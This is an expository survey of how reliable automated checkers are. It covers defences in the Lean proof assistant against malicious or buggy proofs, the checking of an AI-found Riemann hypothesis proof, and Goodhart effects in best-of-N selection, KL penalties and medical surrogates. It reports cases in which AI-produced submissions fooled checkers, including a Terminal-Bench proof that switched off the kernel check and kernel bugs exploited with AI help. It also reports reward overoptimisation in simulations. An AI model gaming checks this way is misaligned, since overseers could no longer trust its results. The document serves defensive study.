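Proof assistants are the most resistant oracles in wide use, largely because they separate finding a proof from checking it. In Lean, a person or an AI system usually builds a proof with tactics, which are programs that search for steps and fill in details. Tactics can be large, complex and full of mistakes, but they produce a fully spelled-out proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed logical rules. The kernel rejects the proof if a tactic has made a mistake in it, so people need to trust only the kernel, however complicated the search was.

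This protects well against accidents, but deliberate deception calls for more care. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page of the Lean Language Reference, counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these may interfere with the checking. Rajan found a Terminal-Bench task on which Lean accepted a false proof because the submission had switched off the kernel's check. The manual recommends a tool called comparator for suspect proofs, which checks a submission against a separate, trusted statement of the theorem.

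The kernel can have bugs too, and AI systems have become good at finding them. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin discovered in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so comparator already guarded against it. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released six days later, fixed a worse bug that worked even through comparator. Ramana Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The developers say they published a fix an hour after receiving the report, in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

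One defence is to have several independently written programs check the same proof. By Aksu's rule, two checkers that each accept 1% of wrong proofs multiply the odds of correctness by 10,000 if their errors are independent. Accidental errors may be close to independent, but an attacker can look for one proof that fools both checkers. Kumar showed that this was possible. The independent checker nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both.

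A stronger defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how the July bugs led him to write con-leche, whose formal proof shows that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. The proof covers every possible input, which testing can't do. If set theory is consistent and the computer runs the program correctly, con-leche's worst-case false acceptance rate is zero.

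Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, so the worry about malicious proofs was still largely theoretical.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These defences had their biggest test on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

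The first check was whether Alpöge's theorem stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. It says that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is ½. Volunteers put this statement in its own file, and two separate tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. This ruled out tampering with the definitions the theorem depends on.

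The next check was on the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author can declare new ones, and so might carelessly or dishonestly assume what they are supposed to prove. Alpöge's theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files. So did the checker lean4lean, although five files passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker gave no verdict because they didn't support a kind of definition used in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on the University of Waterloo's computers and found no errors.

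The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these checkers on an exported copy of the proof. The copy is plain data, so any malicious code in the original files could not have run. Test suites can't fully achieve this separation between the grader and the work being graded.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement takes a few lines and rests on definitions that many people had already studied. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, describes a harder case, the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem also has a Lean proof, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The mathematician had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Until somebody checks them, con-leche's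 guarantee covers only the theorem as those lines define it, which may differ from the intended one.

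## Correlation among the highest-scoring candidates

Few oracles come with a proof like con-leche's. Most return a score, and people usually judge them by how well their scores track quality on average. A common measure is rank accuracy, which is how often the oracle scores a random right answer above a random wrong answer to the same question. But best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring candidate, and candidates at the very top hardly affect an average over all of them.

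### Where the winner comes from

Give each candidate a score quantile $u$, the share of the policy's outputs to the same question that score lower. A random candidate is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. Let $Q(u)$ be the mean true quality of candidates at quantile $u$. Such a candidate wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and its expected true quality is

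$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build on this identity, which they credit to Khalaf and colleagues. The identity shows that only the ranking of the scores matters, so rescaling them has no effect.

Suppose quality is the chance that an answer is right. Let $Q$ be 0.2 in the lower half of the scores, 0.8 from the median to the 99th percentile, and 0.1 in the top 1%, where most answers have fooled the oracle. All $N$ candidates fall below quantile $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the integral splits into three pieces:

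$$V_N = 0.2\,(0.5^N) + 0.8\,(0.99^N - 0.5^N) + 0.1\,(1 - 0.99^N).$$

| Candidates drawn | Winner comes from the top 1% | Winner is right | Winner is right if the top 1% were as good as the rest of the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.15 | 0.80 |

With 58 or more candidates, best-of-N does worse than picking an answer at random. The fault in the oracle that causes this has little effect on average measures. It lowers the oracle's rank accuracy from 80% to 79%, and the correlation between score quantile and correctness from 0.52 to 0.50.

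Rank accuracy does determine the gain from the second candidate. The oracle's choice between two candidates matters only if one is right and the other wrong. If a share $p$ of answers is right and the rank accuracy is $A$, a second candidate therefore raises the chance of a right answer by $p(1-p)(2A-1)$, here from 0.49 to 0.64. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) point out in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that pairwise comparisons control the start of the best-of-N curve and extreme scores its end.

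We can also work out where the curve turns. One more candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best. It takes the winner from below the median to above it if all $N$ earlier candidates were below and the new one is above, and similarly for the 99th percentile. Quality rises by 0.6 at the median and falls by 0.7 at the 99th percentile, so the expected gain from one more candidate is

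$$V_{N+1} - V_N = 0.6\,(0.5^N)(0.5) - 0.7\,(0.99^N)(0.01).$$

This is positive up to $N = 5$ and negative afterwards, so the best number of candidates is six. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_N$ never changes direction more often than $Q$ does. So if quality rises with the score and then falls, as it does here, it is safe to stop adding candidates as soon as an extra one doesn't help.

### How fast large errors become rare

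Suppose the score is true quality plus an error that doesn't depend on quality, and that quality has a maximum. Gui and colleagues show that whether quality falls among the top scorers then depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast large errors become rare.

Suppose half the answers are right, and that right answers have quality 1 and wrong ones quality 0. An answer that scores $s$ is either right with an error of $s-1$ or wrong with an error of $s$. If $p$ is the density of the error, the odds that the answer is right are $p(s-1)/p(s)$. The table gives the probability that an answer scoring $s$ is right for three error distributions, each with scale 1.

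| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A Gaussian density falls by a larger factor with each step into the tail, so an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9. The best explanation of a very high score is therefore a good answer, and best-of-$N$ keeps improving towards the maximum quality as $N$ grows. The improvement is slow because the share of selected answers that are wrong shrinks more slowly than any power of $N$. In this case, a weaker correlation mostly means that best-of-$N$ needs more candidates.

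With Laplace errors, each extra unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor, here about 2.7. A high score can multiply the odds that a candidate is good by at most this factor, so the benefit of best-of-N levels off as N grows.

Heavy-tailed errors behave differently because an error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 99. An extreme score is therefore almost no evidence of a good answer, and the highest-scoring candidate is little better than a random draw. If a moderate number of candidates $N$ helps at all, mean quality rises at first and then falls back to its starting value as $N$ grows.

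### When bad outputs have the most variable scores

The errors may also be larger for bad outputs than for good ones. A reward model might score clear, correct answers consistently but score confused ones anywhere from very low to very high. Suppose half the answers are right, and scores are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time, but an answer that scores 5 is right only 12% of the time. Best-of-N picks a right answer about 64% of the time when $N$ is around 5, and does worse than chance once $N$ passes roughly 60.

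The wider distribution has the higher density at extreme scores even though its mean is lower. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the term $-s^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread, while the mean's contribution grows only in proportion to $s$. For large enough $s$, the squared term dominates. Gui and colleagues prove that selection with this kind of error converges on the quality level whose scores vary most. If that level is low, best-of-N ends up doing worse than random choice, even when the errors are not heavy-tailed.

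Yano and colleagues estimate when the wrong answers catch up. If right answers score higher on average by $d$, but the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is larger by $k$, the turnover comes at roughly

$$N^{*} = e^{d^2/2k^2}.$$

In the example, the formula gives about 7, which is near the peak but far below the roughly 60 at which selection becomes worse than chance, so it indicates only a rough scale. The estimate is also very sensitive to the wrong answers' standard deviation. Lowering that from 1.5 to 1.25 would raise the estimate to about 3,000.

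Bad outputs that are rare among the candidates can still make up most of the selected outputs when there are many candidates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a system that discards the outputs a safety filter rejects and picks the highest-scoring one that remains. A few unsafe outputs get past the filter, and their scores have a much heavier upper tail than those of safe outputs. As the number of candidates increases from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of selected outputs rises from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the mean true reward falls from 0.786 to 0.200.

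### How selective can one safely be?

A high correlation may still allow surprisingly little selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates by score and ask whether score and goal are still positively correlated among those that remain. If the correlation over all candidates is $\rho$, they suggest keeping no less than about

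$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}.$$

| Correlation over all candidates | Smallest safe fraction | Roughly the same selectivity as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about half | best of 2 |
| 0.99 | 14% | best of 7 |
| 0.99995 | 1% | best of 100 |

These figures are for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law, which makes large errors fairly common. They leave out a constant that depends on the power law's exponent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a much milder effect when the goal and the error are both Gaussian. At a correlation of 0.99, their rough limit is then one candidate in 50 billion instead of one in seven.

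The correlation can become negative under a power law because candidates with a lower goal value need a larger error to reach the pass mark, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot by more. If the error density falls as $x^{-\beta}$, a candidate with goal value $g$ that has passed a high mark $m$ scores on average

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With $\beta = 4$ and a pass mark of 3, the worst passing candidates average 4.5 and the best average 4. Past the threshold, further selection starts to lower the average quality of the selected candidates, which eventually falls back to that of a random sample.

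El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use a toy model to simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever it shows them. The measure they use to choose among algorithms underestimates this attachment. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8, which would look respectable in most evaluations. But the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another candidate scored 56,539.

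### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

Training runs commonly limit optimisation pressure with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the oracle's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can score arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the original policy, even though their true quality is no better.

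For example, suppose the original policy produces an output with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Errors above a million then have probability $10^{-18}$. Now suppose a new policy produces such outputs once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. These errors average 1.5 million, so the average score rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The quality of more than 99.99% of outputs is unchanged. A policy that produced larger errors less often could get the same gain in score with an even smaller divergence.

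This doesn't work when the errors have a lighter tail. If errors above $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$, then producing errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by about 10, but it also increases the KL divergence by about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

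They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 ordinary chatbot outputs scores that appeared roughly Gaussian. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The original policy was so unlikely to write these that using the best one 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so more extreme scores may exist.

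If a reward model's errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, optimising harder for its score should not lower quality. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that harder optimisation did lower quality with a different set of reward models, from OpenAI. Those models may have had heavier-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on quality.

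### Errors that depend on quality

Most oracles' errors are unlikely to be independent of an output's quality, since oracles tend to make larger errors on unusual outputs. An expert may judge research proposals well only when they aren't written to manipulate the reader. The most manipulative proposals would then get large positive errors because of what makes them bad, whereas independent noise would be equally likely to favour a good proposal.

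Even a seemingly harmless dependence between error and quality can undo the good results for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard Gaussian distribution. If every output has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, harder selection raises quality without limit. If the oracle instead makes no error on outputs whose quality is above 1 or below −1, it is more accurate overall, but hard selection no longer yields quality above 1. This is because very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors.

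*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* replaces the independence assumption with two specific kinds of dependence. In the milder one, the goal $G$ and the error $\xi$ are jointly Gaussian, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among candidates whose score exceeds a high mark $m$, the average goal value is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

If $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, this is $0.8m$ with no covariance, $0.71m$ with $c = 1$ and $m$ with $c = -1$. The goal keeps rising in each case, even though its correlation with the score among the selected candidates falls to zero. The result assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that $a + c$ is positive. Otherwise, $a + c$ could be negative, but then the score would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start.

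In the other case, the goal value is never negative, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal value is small. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal value to zero, the worst possible value. The goal value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a huge error is then strong evidence that the goal value was tiny. This reverses the usual advice to prefer lighter tails, but only for this form of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier at lower goal values. Selecting for high scores then lowers the goal value without limit.

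### A bound that uses only the correlation

There is a guarantee that requires neither independence nor a particular tail, as long as the policy stays close enough to the one on which people measured the correlation. *Correlated Proxies* proves it for any policy whose outputs the base policy could also have produced. *Correlated Proxies* measures the distance between policies by the chi-squared divergence

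$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy.

To derive the bound, express score and quality in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let $r$ be their correlation there. The score then equals $r$ times quality plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that has mean zero and variance one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting this worst case from the gain in score gives

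$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at quantile $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, so its $\chi^2$ is $N^2/(2N-1) - 1$. If scores are Gaussian under the base policy, the bound gives these figures, all in standard deviations:

| N | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in quality, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain in quality, r = 0.99 |
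|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.10 | 1.57 |
| 256 | 2.83 | −2.32 | 1.25 |

A negative entry means only that the correlation no longer rules out a fall in quality. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting from up to about 50 candidates can't lower quality on average, however the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's limit of about two candidates for the same correlation is compatible with this, because it marks where further selection may stop helping, while the bound concerns whether the final result is still better than the starting point.

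The chi-squared divergence also captures the rare, extreme changes that KL divergence misses. In the example with errors above a million, the policy made some outputs $10^{13}$ times more likely. KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that factor and is 0.0003, whereas chi-squared divergence counts the factor itself and is about 100 million. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergences, a family of penalties that includes a version of chi-squared divergence. They prove that such a penalty caps the rise in the score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, but guaranteeing quality still requires the correlation.

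*Correlated Proxies* tests the idea by training policies on flawed proxies in simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true goal is short commutes. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the main road fast while other drivers waited indefinitely. The table shows the true reward at the best penalty strength for each task (higher is better).

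| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In the first three tasks, the penalty applied to the situations the policy reached as well as the choices it made in them. This mattered most for insulin, where doses slightly smaller than the base policy's look almost the same at each step but eventually take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising only the choices gave no improvement over the base policy in that task. The results are somewhat optimistic, since choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model.

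### Looking for bad tails in practice

To find out how often error tails cause a decline, Gui and colleagues first simulated up to 512 candidates. They tested all 162 combinations of nine kinds of error, six overall correlations from 0.5 to 0.95, and three distributions of quality. When quality was bounded and evenly spread, Gaussian errors never caused a decline, but the four heaviest-tailed error distributions caused one at every correlation.

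A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With the heaviest tail and a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at 12 candidates and had dropped by 0.50 standard deviations by 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 32 candidates and had dropped by 0.30 standard deviations by 512. In a separate set of simulations, errors were Gaussian and largest for bad outputs. In the worst of these, the selected outputs were worse than randomly chosen ones. One oracle had a rank accuracy of 83% even though the quality of its selections declined after 32 candidates.

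Real reward models did better. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, then scored them using four reward models, with and without the question. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, dataset and question setting showed a clear decline. When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. The missing question may not be the whole cause, because the decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the normal chat format was kept.

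They also used a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. They tested thirteen reward models on five kinds of task, which gave 65 combinations. In six of these, the top eighth of responses by score was less accurate than the average response, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of Python problems. For Eurus-RM-7B, one of the six reward models, accuracy was highest when it chose between two candidates. For three others, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy fell as soon as there was a second candidate to choose from, and it was 8 to 17 percentage points lower with 32 candidates than with one.

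The wrong programs that scored highest looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include documentation. Whether the highest-scoring programs were less accurate than average also depended on which model generated them. Among programs by Llama-3-8B, the eighth that Eurus scored highest was 13 points more accurate than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku it was 13 points less accurate. A reward model may therefore be safe to use with one policy but not with another.

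Gui and colleagues turned this into an audit. They split the prompts for each combination in two and used one half to check whether the four highest-scoring of the 32 responses were less accurate than average. If so, they capped the number of candidates at the number that had worked best on that half, then tested the cap on the other half. The caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. A softer rule that favours high scorers without always picking the top one did about as well.

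Rank accuracy predicted the need for a cap almost as well as the tail audit did. Given one test where a cap clearly helped and one where it didn't, the tail audit correctly identified the test that needed the cap 98.3% of the time and rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Rank accuracy worked well because the six bad oracles were bad overall, with rank accuracies between 39% and 54%. No oracle in this collection ranked well on average but failed at the top, which is the dangerous case in theory. That is reassuring, but only for up to 32 candidates and for reward models and policies from around 2024.

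The audit needs correct answers for comparison. Yano and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need them. It fits two Gaussian distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean consists of correct answers. This assumption would fail for the worst oracles above, which tend to score wrong programs higher than correct ones. Another measure that needs no correct answers, the spread of the top scores, did worse than chance at predicting which combinations needed a cap.

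### Faults too rare to see

An audit on 32 candidates can't rule out a decline at 1,000. Suppose two oracles have the same curve $Q$ except in the top fraction $d$ of scores. Their results with best-of-N can differ only if the winner comes from that fraction, so Gui and colleagues obtain the bound

$$|V_N - V'_N| \le R\,\left(1-(1-d)^N\right) \le R\,N d,$$

where $R$ is the difference between the best and worst possible quality. A fault in the top 0.1% can change the result by at most 3% of this range at $N = 32$, but by up to 63% at $N = 1{,}000$. In general a fault in the top fraction $d$ stays nearly invisible until $N$ approaches $1/d$.

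A best-of-N curve therefore doesn't show what happens much beyond the largest $N$ tested, even if it is smooth and a formula has been fitted to it. Suppose an oracle's errors are Gaussian except for one output in a million, whose error is heavy-tailed. With up to 1,000 candidates, the quality of the output it selects differs from that under a purely Gaussian oracle by at most 0.1% of the quality range. With enough candidates, the quality of the selected output approaches the best possible under the Gaussian oracle, but falls back to that of a random draw under the other.

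## Evidence that raising the score raises the goal

The correlations in the previous section hold among outputs that a policy already produces, so they help in picking the best of those outputs. They don't show whether changing something to raise the score also raises the goal, which is where the causal form of Goodhart's law applies.

An online shop that wants more purchases might track clicks. Interest in its products leads visitors to click more and buy more. Exaggerated product titles also attract clicks, but they disappoint visitors, who then buy less. The clicks themselves have no effect on purchases. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, mention this kind of clickbait as a reason why two metrics can rise together across users but move in opposite directions when a company changes its product.

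To put numbers on it, let $I$ be a visitor's interest, with a standard deviation of 1, and $E$ the exaggeration in the titles:

$$\text{clicks} = 20 + 4I + 2E + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{purchases} = 5 + I - \tfrac12 E + \text{noise}.$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 2 for clicks and ½ for purchases. While the titles stay the same, the correlation between clicks and purchases across visitors is $4/\sqrt{20 \times 1.25} = 0.8$, and each extra click is associated with 0.2 extra purchases. Raising $E$ by 1 brings two more clicks but reduces purchases by 0.5, whereas an analyst relying on that association might expect 0.4 more purchases.

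Now suppose the shop runs many experiments. Each one shifts average interest a little, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and exaggeration more, with a standard deviation of 1. Across experiments, the correlation between the effect on clicks and the effect on purchases is

$$\frac{4(0.25^2) - 1(1^2)}{\sqrt{5 \times 0.3125}} = -0.6.$$

Data on more visitors would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.8.

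### What an action does to the measure and to the goal

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between how people's actions affect the measure and how they affect the goal.

In a simple version of the model, the shop's staff can take two actions in amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$. These change the goal by $f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$ and the measure by $g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$, and they cost the staff $\tfrac12a_1^2 + \tfrac12a_2^2$. If the shop pays a bonus of $b$ per unit of the measure, the staff choose $a_1 = bg_1$ and $a_2 = bg_2$. The gain in the goal, less the cost of the effort, is then

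$$b\,(f_1g_1 + f_2g_2) - \tfrac12 b^2(g_1^2 + g_2^2).$$

The best bonus and the gain it brings are

$$b^{*} = \frac{f \cdot g}{|g|^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \tfrac12 |f|^2\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions $f$ and $g$. Paying for the goal itself would bring $\tfrac12|f|^2$, so $\cos^2\theta$ is the share of the possible gain that the measure can deliver.

Suppose the two actions are making products more interesting and exaggerating their titles, where negative exaggeration means making titles more accurate. With the effects given above, $f = (1, -\tfrac12)$ and, for clicks, $g = (4, 2)$. The cosine is 0.6, so optimising for clicks can achieve 36% of the possible gain. If the shop instead counts the items visitors add to their baskets, and that count depends on interest but not on exaggeration, then $g = (1, 0)$ and the share is 80%.

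The formula doesn't include the correlation between the levels of the measure and the goal. Suppose clicks and purchases both rise at weekends, so their daily totals have a correlation of 0.95, while the basket count is noisy and its correlation with purchases is only 0.5. The basket count is still the better measure to reward.

Noise, Baker's other parameter, matters if the staff dislike uncertain pay. It then adds the term $r\sigma^2$ to the denominator, giving $b^{*} = f\cdot g/(|g|^2 + r\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $r$ is the staff's aversion to risk. Averaging over more days reduces the noise but not the distortion.

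### Drugs that improved the surrogate

Medicine has long tested proxies against the outcomes they stand for. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) defines a surrogate end point as a biological measure that doctors can get sooner, more cheaply or less invasively than the true health outcome, and use to infer a treatment's effect on that outcome.

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with extra, premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed these beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) explains that nobody knew whether the drugs reduced the risk of death.

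The trial tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, against placebo. Patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. Before randomising each patient, the investigators checked that a drug could suppress that patient's premature beats, so they knew that the drugs improved the surrogate in these patients.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows:

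| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| other causes | 3 | 5 |
| all causes | 63 | 26 |

In the totals Journal Watch reports, 8.3% of patients on a drug died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The trial didn't establish how the drugs caused the extra deaths. If the premature beats had only been a symptom of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed the death rate. The extra deaths therefore suggest that the drugs also did harm that the count of premature beats didn't measure.

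*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Evidence about a surrogate, favourable or not, applies to the treatments and patients studied.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989, Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the key condition is that the surrogate captures everything that the treatment does to the outcome:

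$$\lambda_T(t \mid S, Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S).$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the risk of the outcome at time $t$, $S$ is the patient's surrogate readings so far, and $Z$ is the treatment. Once you know the readings, learning the treatment shouldn't change your estimate of the risk. The count of premature beats can't have met this condition in CAST. Fewer beats were associated with a lower risk of death, so if the count had captured everything the drugs did, deaths would have fallen.

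*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Checking the key condition requires a trial that measured the true outcome, and a trial may find no remaining treatment effect only because it is too small to detect one. Something unmeasured may also influence both the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that comparing patients with the same surrogate reading is then not equivalent to fixing the reading by experiment.

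Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that surrogates can mislead even when they meet several of the proposed definitions. A treatment can improve the surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the outcome, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. They called this the surrogate paradox. It can occur even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, as in this invented case with two groups of patients that doctors can't tell apart:

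| Patients | Drug's effect on the surrogate | Effect of a good reading on survival | Drug's effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | bad to good | +5 points | +5 points |
| 40% | good to bad | +30 points | −30 points |
| average | +20 points | +15 points | −9 points |

The drug raises the share of patients with a good reading from 40% to 60%, and a good reading helps everyone. But the drug takes good readings away from the patients who benefit most from them. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to unobserved confounders, in this case the group each patient belongs to.

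Statisticians can avoid some of these problems by comparing many past trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome, then measure how well the first predicts the second across trials. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) notes that medical researchers distinguish this trial-level association from the individual-level association among patients. In the shop, the individual-level correlation is 0.8 and the trial-level correlation is −0.6. Researchers often report the square of the trial-level correlation. Since −0.6 and +0.6 both give 0.36, they also need to report the sign.

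### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Online platforms can make this comparison on a much larger scale. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most experiments are too short to measure the company's long-term goals, such as whether people still use the service after six months. The company therefore looks for a faster metric that responded to past changes in the same way as the long-term one.

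Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new experiment and the true long-term effect:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + v/\tau^2}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect on the proxy between experiments, and $v$ is the variance of the error in measuring that effect. Larger experiments reduce $v$, so the best proxy depends on experiment size. Suppose proxy A has $\rho = 0.9$ and $v/\tau^2 = 8$, and proxy B has $\rho = 0.5$ and $v/\tau^2 = 0.56$. A's quality is 0.30 and B's is 0.40, but with 16 times as many users, A's rises to 0.73 and B's only to 0.49.

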